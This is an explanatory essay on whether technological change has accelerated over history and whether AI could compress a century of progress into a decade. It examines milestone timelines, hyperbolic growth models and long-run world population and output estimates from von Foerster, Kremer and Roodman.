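# Has technological change sped up over history, and could AI speed it up again?

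## What it means for technological change to speed up

Technological change is the process by which people invent new tools and methods, improve them and bring them into general use. For more than a century, writers have claimed that this process is speeding up, so that as much now changes in one lifetime as once changed in many centuries. Max Roser gives a typical version in Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023), where he writes that some 2.4 million years separate the first stone tools from the control of fire, while 66 years separate the Wright brothers' first flight from the moon landing. He also makes the newer argument that, because intelligence drives innovation, artificial intelligence (AI) could speed up technological change again, so that changes that now take decades would happen in a year or less.

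We can't test whether technological change has sped up, or whether AI could speed it up again, until someone chooses what to measure. Alvin Toffler, the journalist who brought the older claim of a speedup to a mass readership, conceded in *Future Shock* (1970) that there is "no absolute way to measure change". He settled for counting events within a fixed interval of time. The result depends heavily on which events are counted, and Toffler added that one must define them first.

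### Four meanings of "pace"

People who say that technology is moving fast may mean that inventors are producing more new things per decade, such as drugs, machines and discoveries. They may also mean that existing things are improving quickly, as when a dollar buys more computation each year, or that new products are spreading quickly, measured by the years between a product's first sale and its presence in most homes. Many people have in mind the effect of technology on daily life or on economic output. Economists usually gauge the effect on output with total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital.

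Economists class both electricity and information technology as general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, set three conditions: many sectors use the technology as an input, it has room to keep improving, and each improvement makes research in those sectors more productive. For instance, a better electric motor lets a toolmaker design machines that a steam engine could not drive. The US National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines, the factory system, semiconductors and the internet among its examples.

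*General Purpose Technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) compares the American electrification era, which it dates from 1894 to 1930, with an information-technology era that begins in 1971. Information technology improved much faster than electricity, as measured by the fall in its relative price, but electricity spread faster and more evenly across sectors. Productivity growth tended to be lower in both eras than in other periods. It slowed at the start of each, and the slowdown was worse in the information-technology era. Which era was faster therefore depends on whether one measures performance, spread or output.

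Daily life can change at a different rate from all of these. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, argued this against Toffler in a 1971 note also titled *Future Shock*. Nuclear power was a great technical change, he wrote, but it made no difference to him when he pressed the light switch. Between 1890 and 1930, electric lighting, central heating, telephones, cars, films and radio came into common use, and suburbs and households without servants became common with them. McCarthy thought that daily life had changed much less in the thirty years before 1971. Television, he argued, only strengthened what radio had begun, and mass air travel mattered less socially than mass rail travel had a century earlier. This is one man's judgement, mostly about middle-class Americans, and he offered no measurements. But Toffler's statistics do not refute it, since most of them measure other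 things, such as top speeds, book titles and tons of coal.

Toffler's figures on how fast technologies spread came from a study by Robert Young of the Stanford Research Institute, who measured the time between an electrical appliance's first sale and its peak production. The average was 34 years for appliances introduced in the United States before 1920 and eight years for those introduced between 1939 and 1959. The lag may well have shortened, but the size of the drop is suspect. By 1970 nobody could have observed a 34-year lag for a product launched in 1939 or later, so the second group could include only lags shorter than that.

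### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Even if everyone agrees on which quantity to measure, its growth can speed up in two senses. It may gain more units each year than the year before, or it may gain a higher percentage each year than the year before. The difference is easiest to see with three quantities that all start at 1 and reach 2 after twenty years.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
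|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 35 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 40 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |
| 100 | 6 | 32 | – |

The linear quantity gains the same amount every year, which is an ever smaller percentage of what is already there. The exponential one doubles every twenty years for ever. Five doublings fit into a century, so it rises 32-fold, and its percentage growth stays at about 3.5% a year throughout. In the hyperbolic case each doubling takes half as long as the one before: twenty years, then ten, then five. The running total of those intervals (20, 30, 35, 37.5 years and so on) creeps ever closer to forty years without reaching it, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 40 and the curve heads for infinity at that date. No real quantity gets there. A hyperbolic fit is therefore a description of some stretch of the past plus a warning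 that something must give way before the date in question. (The equation behind it matters mainly for estimates of world output over thousands of years.)

Much of the disagreement over acceleration is about the difference between the second and third columns. Under exponential growth, each decade adds more new output than the last, so people can correctly say that more is changing than in their parents' day, even though the percentage growth rate is constant. The stronger claim, that technological change has accelerated over history, is true only if doubling times have shrunk.

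### The S-curve

Most individual technologies start slowly, grow fast in the middle and level off as they approach a ceiling, so they follow neither pattern for long. The ceiling may be physical, such as the limit on an engine's efficiency, or social, as when every household already has a telephone. A graph of this growth over time looks like a stretched S.

The early part of an S-curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential, which makes forecasting difficult. In the standard version, the logistic curve, percentage growth is proportional to the share of the ceiling still unfilled. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 1,000. While it is small, nearly the whole ceiling is unfilled, so growth barely slows. By the time an unlimited exponential has doubled five times, it has reached 32 and the S-curve has reached 31, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. After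 the exponential has doubled ten times, the figures are 1,024 and about 506. After fifteen doublings, they are 32,768 and about 970.

In Resilience's *Re-Reading Future Shock 50 Years On* (2020), the futurist Andrew Curry argues that Toffler mistook the steep middle of an S-curve for a new normal. Toffler's main example was transport. Steam locomotives reached 100 miles an hour in the 1880s, aircraft passed 400 by 1938, and by the 1960s astronauts were circling the earth at 18,000. Curry objects that a train and a space capsule are not comparable, and notes that transport speeds have stagnated since. But even if each technology follows an S-curve, overall growth can stay steady or even accelerate, because another technology may take over when one nears its ceiling. Jet engines took over from propellers in this way. After 1970 nothing comparable took over from jets in passenger travel, and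 nobody could have predicted that from the earlier curve.

### What a century in a decade would require

The newer claim is usually about compression, meaning that development that would have taken a long period at the past pace happens in a much shorter one. For output, this has an exact meaning. An economy that grows by 2% a year multiplies its output by about 7.2 in a century. To do the same in ten years, it must grow by about 22% a year, so that each year brings as much growth as ten years did before. Its doubling time falls from 35 years to three and a half. The required rate depends on the starting pace, and is about 10.5% for an economy that had been growing by 1% a year and about 34% for one that had been growing by 3%.

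A single step up to a higher, steady rate is enough for compression in this sense. Growth need not be hyperbolic, and the rate may drop back when the decade ends. A century of invention also need not show up as 22% growth in output. The electrical and computer eras both brought great inventions along with sluggish productivity, and a burst of laboratory discoveries could likewise come years before factories and clinics put them to use.

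MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI will probably compress a century of technological change into a decade. To convey what that would be like, they imagine the events of 1925–2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific comes in late 1925, and people first walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours.

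They point out that if everything sped up equally, the same history would just run faster and nobody living through it would notice. The speed-up matters because people and institutions would not keep pace. In their second version of the thought experiment, the calendar stays the same but people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Decisions that once got weeks of discussion would get hours, and so the difference in speed begins to become a difference in kind.

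### From Henry Adams to Vernor Vinge

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), the American historian Henry Adams gave the idea its first famous numerical form. Using coal as his measure, he estimated that the power the world drew from it doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold rise. Part of that rise came from better engines, since by his own account a ton of coal yielded three or four times as much power at the end as at the start. He checked the rate against ocean steamers. Starting from 30,000 horsepower in 1905 and halving it every ten years gives 234 for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

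The part of Adams's law that he measured, a constant ten-year doubling, is plain exponential growth, with no acceleration in percentage terms. The acceleration comes from the centuries before 1800, for which he had no series. He assumed a doubling time of fifty years, or perhaps twenty-five, and remarked that "the period matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". He then offered a formula in which each century's force is the square of the previous century's, and granted that any other formula would do as well.

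His forecast also did poorly. At his ratio, power would have grown about a thousandfold between 1900 and 2000. Toffler quotes the physicist Homi Bhabha's estimate that the world's energy use rose about tenfold between 1850 and the middle of the twentieth century. The two men were not measuring quite the same thing, but more efficient engines could not plausibly explain so large a difference. Adams did recognize that growth might reach a limit, writing that if the human mind behaved like a vegetable, it must reach its limits of growth.

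The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". This one-sentence paraphrase doesn't make clear which of them said what, and it describes only an appearance, but later writers treat it as von Neumann's prediction. Von Neumann's own 1955 essay, available online as Fortune's *Can We Survive Technology* (2013), concerns a different limit. He argued that the accelerating industrial revolution had been safe as long as it could expand over more territory and into larger political units, and that it ran out of room in the twentieth century.

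In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good described how machines could speed up technological change. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before 2000.

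Five years later, Toffler proposed a mechanism of his own that didn't involve thinking machines. He argued that technology feeds on itself because every new device can combine with all the existing ones, so possible combinations multiply far faster than devices do. The arithmetic is right, since ten devices allow more than a thousand combinations and twenty allow more than a million, but we can't infer from this how many are worth building. His most quoted image divides the last 50,000 years into 800 lifetimes of about 62 years, of which people spent 650 in caves and only the last two with electric motors. Ray Kurzweil later built his case around similar timelines. Toffler also reported that output in the rich countries was doubling about every fifteen years "and the doubling times are shrinking". Shrinking doubling times imply hyperbolic growth, yet when he worked out what this meant for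 a child born in 1970, he assumed exponential growth, with five equal doublings in seventy years for a 32-fold rise. Neither pattern has held up. Curry observes that 1970 was almost the last moment at which anyone could claim such growth rates for the richer countries.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge described the acceleration of technology as the central feature of the century and Good's machine as its next step. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates on the remarkably steady improvement of computer hardware, so he was inferring a break in history from a smooth trend. He also allowed that the break might not come. If engineers could not automate chip design as it grew more complex, hardware performance would level off, and the result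 would look like a golden age but also be an end of progress.

Vinge distinguished faster change from a change in kind more sharply than his predecessors did. He thought that without superhuman intelligence, acceleration would bring only an excess of new technology that society never properly absorbed. He compared the arrival of such intelligence to an earlier step in evolution. Natural selection tests solutions on living animals, whereas people can test them in their heads, thousands of times faster, and that ability made people a new source of invention. By this standard, a new era begins when the source of invention changes, and the growth rate is secondary. Human laboratories that somehow worked ten times faster would not qualify, even though they would make a century of progress in a decade. A new era would begin if machines took over the design of their own successors, a process now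 known as recursive self-improvement, even if output grew for some years at the old rate of 2%.

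## Timelines of great inventions

The most familiar evidence for acceleration is a dated list of inventions in which the gaps shrink towards the present. Roser drew his timeline for Our World in Data as a spiral because a straight line would have crammed nearly all the inventions into one end. Each turn covers 200,000 years. The first stone tools, from 3.4 million years ago, are at the centre, and the control of fire comes twelve turns later. Roser unrolled the spiral for the last 12,000 years to fit in farming, the wheel and writing, which came several thousand years apart, and he stretched the line again from 1800 onwards.

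Roser concludes that for most of the past, people grew old with the technologies they had known as children, while in recent generations people have commonly lived to use things that were unimaginable when they were young. This claim doesn't depend on exact dates, which vary between lists. Roser's date for stone tools rests on cut marks on two fossil bones from Ethiopia, and his date for fire rests on burned bone and plant ash from a South African cave. *Modelling singularities in macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) reprints two other lists that put the first stone tools nearer two million years ago and fire between 700,000 and 325,000 years ago. In all three lists, fire came roughly a million years or more after stone tools.

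### Kurzweil's straight line

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) generalizes from such timelines to a law. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution and argues that both speed up because each stage supplies the tools for making the next. In his account, a method such as shrinking transistors brings exponential growth until it reaches its limits, and then another method takes over. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also spend more on improving it, so the growth rate itself rises.

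His best-measured case is computing. Using data on 49 machines, he calculated that the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. Because the doubling times shrank, growth accelerated in percentage terms, but this covers only one technology.

For technology as a whole, Kurzweil (2005) relied on milestones. The main chart in *The Singularity Is Near* plots each event by how long ago it happened and how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, with each equal step multiplying the number of years by ten, so billions of years and tens of years fit on one page. The points fall close to a straight line from the origin of life to the personal computer, which came fourteen years before the World Wide Web. Kurzweil denied that the line depended on his choice of events, and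 offered a second plot that combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The line in that plot was thicker but had the same direction.

Such a line means the gap after each event is a roughly constant fraction of the event's age. In the matching formula from Bellina and colleagues, the number of milestones per year is about 2 divided by the number of years left until 2029. This gives one milestone per millennium 2,000 years before that date and one per century 200 years before it. The rate grows hyperbolically and reaches infinity in 2029, or in 2027 for a separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov.

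Bellina and colleagues warn that nobody can reliably estimate the date of a singularity, because the statistical error is large and the estimate changes with the last observation. Their own appendix shows how easily dates can go wrong, placing the internet five years before 2020 when the original list counted five years before 2000. A twenty-year error is invisible on a chart covering ten billion years, but it matters a great deal for a singularity that is supposedly a few years away.

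### Modis and the slowdown

Kurzweil's milestone data came largely from the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, who drew the opposite conclusion from them. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) assumed that all milestones were equally important. He calculated the complexity each one added by dividing its importance by the time until the next, so a shorter gap meant a larger increase in complexity. He fitted both an exponential and an S-curve, preferred the S-curve, and concluded that the rate of change had already peaked.

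*Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that the same data can be read as the first half of an S-curve or as the run-up to a singularity. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) conceded that the S-curve fitted only a little better and that the uncertainties were too great to take the fits seriously. He relied instead on a general rule that all natural growth follows an S-curve. But new S-curves can take over from old ones, as jets took over from propellers, so the rule doesn't show that technology as a whole is near a ceiling.

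The two curves made different forecasts. Counting from the internet, which Modis dated to 1995, the exponential put the next milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and the S-curve put the next one around 2033. About twenty years after *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported in an update that none of the exponential's three milestones had appeared. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) counted AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023. That is fifteen years after the exponential's first date and ten years before the S-curve's, so the S-curve came closer, but Modis both made the forecasts and chose the milestone and its date.

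He now expects the next cluster of breakthroughs around 2050 and places the present near the top of a bell-shaped curve. He adds that the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997 and that complexity seems to lag population growth by about 25 years, though he grants that this doesn't prove causation. His own dates show no decline so far, so the downward half of the curve is entirely extrapolation. The last four gaps in his list are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years, with the shortest being the most recent.

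### How a list can speed up by itself

People who compile timelines know the recent past in much more detail than the distant past. The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) gives the example of someone living in 1600, who would list as many great events for the preceding century as we would for the twentieth. A compiler today reduces that list to "the Reformation" but includes radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors and the internet for the twentieth century.

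A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose people made exactly one major invention every ten years for 10,000 years, and someone compiling a timeline today recalls every invention from the last century, one in ten from the nine centuries before that, and one in a hundred from any earlier time.

| Years ago | Inventions made | Inventions recalled | Typical gap in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
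| 1,000–10,000 | 900 | 9 | 1,000 years |
| 100–1,000 | 90 | 9 | 100 years |
| 0–100 | 10 | 10 | 10 years |

The finished list has 28 entries, and they appear to speed up a hundredfold, although the true rate never changed.

Compilers also choose milestones after the fact and decide how much each one covers. Modis counts electricity, the telephone, radio, the car and the aeroplane as a single milestone called modern physics. If he split it into five, the gaps around 1900 would shrink to a few years, and complexity would rise sharply by his formula. Kurzweil's chart gives one point each to the origin of life, the computer and the personal computer. If events differ this much in size, the gaps between them don't measure the rate of any one thing.

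The same blog post derives a simpler explanation for the straight line. Anyone who wants to show both the origin of life and the internet on one timeline will naturally mark it in powers of ten and spread the events fairly evenly along it. If the spacing is exactly even, each event is *k* times as old as the next, where *k* is a constant. An event that happened *t* years ago is then followed by one *t*/*k* years ago, and the gap between them, *t*(1 − 1/*k*), is always the same fraction of *t*. With *k* = 2, the events might lie 1,600, 800, 400 and 200 years ago, and the gaps of 800, 400 and 200 years are each half the age of the earlier event. Plotting the gaps against the ages on log-log axes therefore gives a straight line, whatever the events are.

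The plot also hides departures from the line. Technology Liberation Front's *A Cute Gimmick* (2006) observes that doubling or halving a value barely moves a point. Kurzweil's axes cover about nine powers of ten, so an error of a factor of two shifts a point by about a thirtieth of the axis. Events spaced evenly over ten billion years would form a flat row instead of the line. But the line would appear whether change really accelerated or the compiler chose events evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, so we can't tell from the plot which explanation is right.

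Technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that someone drawing the chart in 1800 would have seen the line heading for 1800. The table below uses Modis's latest dates to check this. It gives the gap after each of five milestones as a share of the milestone's age, first as seen from 2000 and then as seen from 1800.

| Milestone | Years to the next | Share of its age in 2000 | Share of its age in 1800 |
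|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, first cities | 4,620 | 46% | 47% |
| Wheel, writing | 2,914 | 53% | 56% |
| Classical thought | 1,121 | 44% | 48% |
| Zero, decimals | 928 | 66% | 76% |
| Printing, scientific method | 287 | 59% | 100% |

The last figure is 100% because Modis dates the next milestone, the industrial revolution, to 1800 itself. Measured from either year, the gap between each event and the next is about half the event's age or more, and the pace seems to approach infinity around the year the timeline is drawn.

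The journalist Kevin Drum made a related point in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) by extending Kurzweil's line to the present, which made the singularity appear imminent rather than forty years away. Kurzweil replied that extending a log-log plot is invalid and that the proper test is exponential growth on a linear time axis. By that rule, his milestone chart can't support any date for a singularity. He answered Kelly in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006) that by singularity he meant a horizon beyond which it is hard to see, not a point of infinity, although a horizon can also move with the observer.

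### Independent lists and very long gaps

Kurzweil's defence was that many lists agree. But Modis explained that Kurzweil's fifteen lists are less independent than they look. Modis had collected fourteen of them. One had no dates, so he added them, and another consisted of his own guesses. The fifteenth was an average of thirteen of the others. Only Sagan's list covered the whole span from the big bang to the internet with its own dates, and one of the weaker sources was a biology professor's class assignment on the web.

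Panov's list is better evidence, and *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* describes his curve as a mirror image of Kurzweil's. But agreement between lists mainly shows that the dates aren't random. The compilers all live in the present and know recent history best, and averaging their lists doesn't remove that shared bias.

A much better reply is that the prehistoric gaps are too long for poor recall to plausibly explain. If people had made one major invention every twenty years between the first stone tools and the control of fire, they would have made 120,000. Archaeologists have certainly missed some, since wood, hide and fibre rot. But even if they have missed 99 out of every 100, the average gap would still be 24,000 years, or more than 300 lifetimes. So Roser's conclusion stands: a person today sees far more technological change in a lifetime than a person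 in the Old Stone Age did.

The lists provide much less evidence about the last two centuries. Only a handful of milestones fall in that period, and regrouping two or three of them can turn a speedup into a slowdown. The lists also can't distinguish exponential from hyperbolic growth, because the gaps between milestones would shrink under either. US patents, which aren't selected by historians, grew exponentially rather than hyperbolically, according to Bellina and colleagues. Testing whether percentage growth has risen requires a quantity measured over time, such as estimates of world output, rather than a list of dates.

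### Twenty years of progress by 2014

Kurzweil also wrote in 2005 that the rate of progress was doubling every decade and that the twentieth century amounted to about twenty years of progress at the rate of 2000. He predicted that the next twenty years' worth would take only fourteen years, to 2014, and that another twenty would take seven, to 2021. He repeated this almost word for word in *Reinventing humanity* (2006), published in The Futurist.

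The arithmetic is roughly right. If the rate of progress doubles smoothly every ten years, the total progress in the *T* years after 2000, measured in years at the 2000 rate, is (10/ln 2)(2^(*T*/10) − 1). That gives about 24 years' worth by 2014 and another 24 by 2021. His other figures fit the formula less closely. He predicted a century of progress in 25 years, but the formula gives 67 years' worth. He also predicted about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century, compared with about 14,800 from the formula.

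The claim is that the years from 2000 to 2014 brought as much technological change as the entire twentieth century, and that the next seven years did so again. On any everyday reading, this prediction failed. The twentieth century brought aeroplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power, television, computers and the moon landing. Between 2000 and 2014 came smartphones, social media and cheap genome sequencing, and by 2021 there were also mRNA vaccines, reusable rocket boosters and much better machine learning. Few people would call either later period equal to the whole twentieth century. To keep pace, productivity growth would have had to double by 2010 and again by 2020, but in the rich countries it fell.

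The prediction is harder to score strictly, because Kurzweil never defined a year of progress. His 2001 essay put the twentieth century at about 25 such years, not twenty. Even for his favourite technology, computing, the result depends on how progress is measured. If the computing speed a dollar buys had kept doubling every year after 2000, as he expected, it would have risen about 16,000-fold by 2014. That absolute gain would have dwarfed everything achieved before 2000, and the prediction would have succeeded spectacularly. But it would have failed badly if progress were counted in doublings, since there would have been only fourteen after 2000, against roughly forty or more in the twentieth century by his own figures.

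Some of Kurzweil's narrower predictions are easier to judge. He expected supercomputers to have the raw power to emulate human intelligence by 2010, and The Futurist gives his estimate of the power required as 10^16 calculations per second. Japan's K computer reached that speed in 2011, though it may not be enough to emulate a brain. He did worse with medicine. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil thought five to ten years more likely. The powerful weight-loss drugs that eventually arrived work largely by making people want to eat less. Kurzweil also expected the main breakthroughs in molecular manufacturing around 2025, but nobody has yet built a general-purpose machine that assembles products molecule by molecule. He predicts that AI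 will surpass human thinking in 2029.

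## Estimates of world output and population since prehistory

Scholars have estimated the world's population and economic output for dates as far back as a million years ago. Unlike a list of milestones, these series can show whether percentage growth has risen. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) puts world output at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC and $74 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars, a 46,000-fold rise. At 3% a year, close to the recent rate, that rise would take about 360 years, but it took 12,000. Growth must therefore have been far slower for most of history than it is now. Even a tenfold error in the estimate for 10,000 BC would change the 360-year figure by only about 80 years.

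Researchers disagree about how growth sped up. If the growth rate rose smoothly as the economy got bigger, another acceleration would continue a very old pattern. If it jumped with the start of farming, the industrial revolution, or both, we have only one or two examples to learn from.

Estimates of world output before about 1800 are mostly estimates of population. The English economist Thomas Malthus argued that better farming let more children survive, until population growth pushed income per person back down to subsistence. In such a world, better technology leads to more people rather than higher incomes, so economists treat population as a rough measure of technology.

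### How the series are built

Most of the series take their population figures for 10,000 BC onwards from the *Atlas of World Population History* (McEvedy and Jones, 1978). Compilers of such figures use censuses where they exist, as in ancient China and Rome, and otherwise estimate how many people a given kind of farming could feed. McEvedy and Jones admitted that their early figures were hypothetical, but added that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Roodman (2020) explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that later authors largely copied or adjusted earlier figures. Agreement between published series is therefore only weak evidence that they are accurate.

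The figures for earlier dates are even less reliable. Many series rely on three estimates by the ecologist Edward Deevey (1960). He estimated one million people for 300,000 BC by multiplying a guessed population density of 0.012 people per square kilometre by a guessed inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres.

World output is population multiplied by income per person. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated income per person for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and several later dates. For 10,000 BC, Roodman multiplies Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, $400 a year, by four million people to get his $1.6 billion. Roodman fills the gaps before 1500 by assuming that income per person moved in the same direction as population. In his series, income per person therefore falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death became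 richer.

The economist Brad DeLong (1998) produced the first output series covering a million years. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each additional percentage point of population growth had gone with about $1,165 more income per person, and DeLong used this relation to estimate income in all earlier periods. His estimates rise from $404 in the year 1 to $494 in 1000, whereas those Maddison later published fall from $467 to $453.

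Until 1500, world output in these series is little more than population multiplied by a nearly constant income, so it can't independently confirm a pattern in the population figures. The population estimates in HYDE, a database for climate modelling, have a stated margin of error of 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. The true figure for 10,000 BC could therefore lie anywhere between zero and eight million.

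### Doomsday, 13 November 2026

In 1960, the cybernetics researcher Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* in the journal Science. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population over the previous 2,000 years. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives the result as

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

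where N is the population and t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026, when it becomes infinite. The three authors didn't expect this to happen, and they chose the exact day as a joke. The table compares their curve with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Von Foerster's curve | Actual population |
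|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 2026 | infinite on 13 November | 8.3 billion |

For about three decades after 1960, the world had more people than the curve predicted. But annual population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968, and the population fell below the curve in the 1990s. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) restates von Foerster's finding as a rule that the growth rate is proportional to the population, with every billion people adding half a percentage point to annual growth. By this rule, today's population of 8.3 billion should be growing by about 4% a year, but it is growing by less than 1%.

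The general form of the equation is

dy/dt = a·y^(1+B),

where y is the size of the population or economy, and a and B are constants. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, g = a·y^B. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is above zero, growth rises with size and is therefore hyperbolic. Von Foerster's exponent of 0.99 is 1/B, so his B was about 1 and each doubling of the population doubled its growth rate.

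Integrating the equation from today's size up to infinity gives the time left before the singularity, which is 1/(B·g) years. Roodman estimates that B is about 0.55 for world output, so with growth of 3% a year, the time left is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. The first doubling takes 19 years, the second 13 and the third 9, and each doubling takes about 68% as long as the one before.

The 61-year figure holds only if growth keeps rising at the assumed pace, so it is not a forecast. An economy that grows by a steady 3% a year is always 61 years from its singularity. The figure is also very sensitive to the inputs. It rises to 91 years if growth is 2%, and falls to 33 if growth is 3% but B is 1.

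Fits to other data put the singularity at different dates. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), Maddison's output figures for the years 1 to 1973 fit a curve that became infinite on 23 July 2005. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, fitted both population and output and got 2052, give or take ten years. They took the singularity as a sign that the character of growth would change around then, and thought the change might already have begun. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* extrapolated from separate periods in DeLong's series. Growth between the years 0 and 500 implied a singularity between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 implied one around 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 implied one in the late twentieth century.

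*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives von Foerster's hyperbola as an approximation to a more general growth equation. The approximation is good only while the population is small enough to have little effect on its own growth rate. It fails as the curve approaches its singularity, which is a reason to distrust the end of such a curve.

### More people, more ideas, more people

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer explained why growth might rise with population size. Any number of people can use an idea without using it up, as when a million farmers copy the same plough. If everyone has the same small chance of inventing something, a larger population produces more inventions, and everyone benefits from each of them. The inventions then allow the population to grow further.

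This leads to von Foerster's curve as follows. Suppose that p people with technology A produce A·p^α on a fixed amount of land, where α is below 1 because each extra worker adds less output than the last. Income per person is then A·p^(α−1). If population always grows until income is back at subsistence, a 1% improvement in technology raises population by about 1/(1−α) percent. If technology also improves at a rate proportional to the number of potential inventors, p, then population must grow at a rate proportional to p as well, which is the general equation with B equal to 1.

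Kremer combined Deevey's early figures with those of McEvedy and Jones. Roodman reports that Kremer estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, for the period from a million years ago to 1960. The estimate is about 11 standard errors above zero, but the standard error takes the population figures as given and doesn't account for wrong guesses in them.

Kremer's other test depends less on those figures. When the ice age ended about 12,000 years ago, rising seas cut off several groups of people from one another. If larger populations invent more, the groups that started with more land and people should have ended up with better technology and denser settlement. By about 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had roughly five people per square kilometre, the Americas about one for every three square kilometres, and Australia about one for every forty. Tasmania's people had simpler tools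 than mainland Australians, and the inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, had died out.

The order matches the theory, and five regions would fall into the right order by chance only once in 120 times. But larger land masses also had more plants and animals worth domesticating, so the Old World might have led even if its population had started out smaller. Another geographic explanation comes from Jared Diamond, who has argued that inventions spread slowly through Africa because it runs north to south, across different climates. Even if population was the cause, comparing the regions at a single date can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly. Roodman considered fitting his model to separate regions but found the data too thin.

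### Roodman's simulated histories

Von Foerster's curve has no room for plagues, wars or lucky inventions. Roodman added them by writing the growth equation as

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW,

where Y is world output. The term with s is the part of growth that rises with size, and δ represents steady losses, such as forgotten knowledge and worn-out equipment. The last term adds a random shock at every moment, with σ setting its strength. Because each shock changes Y, it also changes all later growth, so an early plague can delay an industrial revolution by centuries.

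Roodman fitted this equation to world output since 10,000 BC and got a B of 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. He used the fitted equation to simulate 10,000 alternative histories from the same starting point. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories. When he ran the simulation forward from 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that output would never become infinite was about one in 10^69. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model gives even odds that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

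Those odds assume that the equation is right. The median date of 2047 is also much earlier than the simple formula's date of 2080, which is 61 years after 2019. A singularity 28 years away corresponds to growth of about 6.5% a year, roughly what Roodman's curve predicts for an economy of 2019's size. The world economy was growing at about half that rate, so it had already fallen well behind the curve. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median date was 2031, so another 19 years of ordinary growth made the date 16 years later.

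Roodman also tested whether his model could have predicted known history. He fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated growth to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. In the same test for later dates, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, while all four figures since 1990 were low. If the model were right, high and low results would be scattered at random. Instead, the industrial revolution was faster than the model predicted from earlier data, and recent growth has been slower and steadier.

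The model does even worse with other measures. When it is fitted to population alone, the median date is 2175. When it is fitted to income per person, the typical simulated history reaches infinity by 6600 BC. Income barely changed for thousands of years and then rose very quickly, and one smooth curve can't fit both periods. When Roodman included the data back to a million years ago, the estimated chance of humanity ever taking off was only about 2%.

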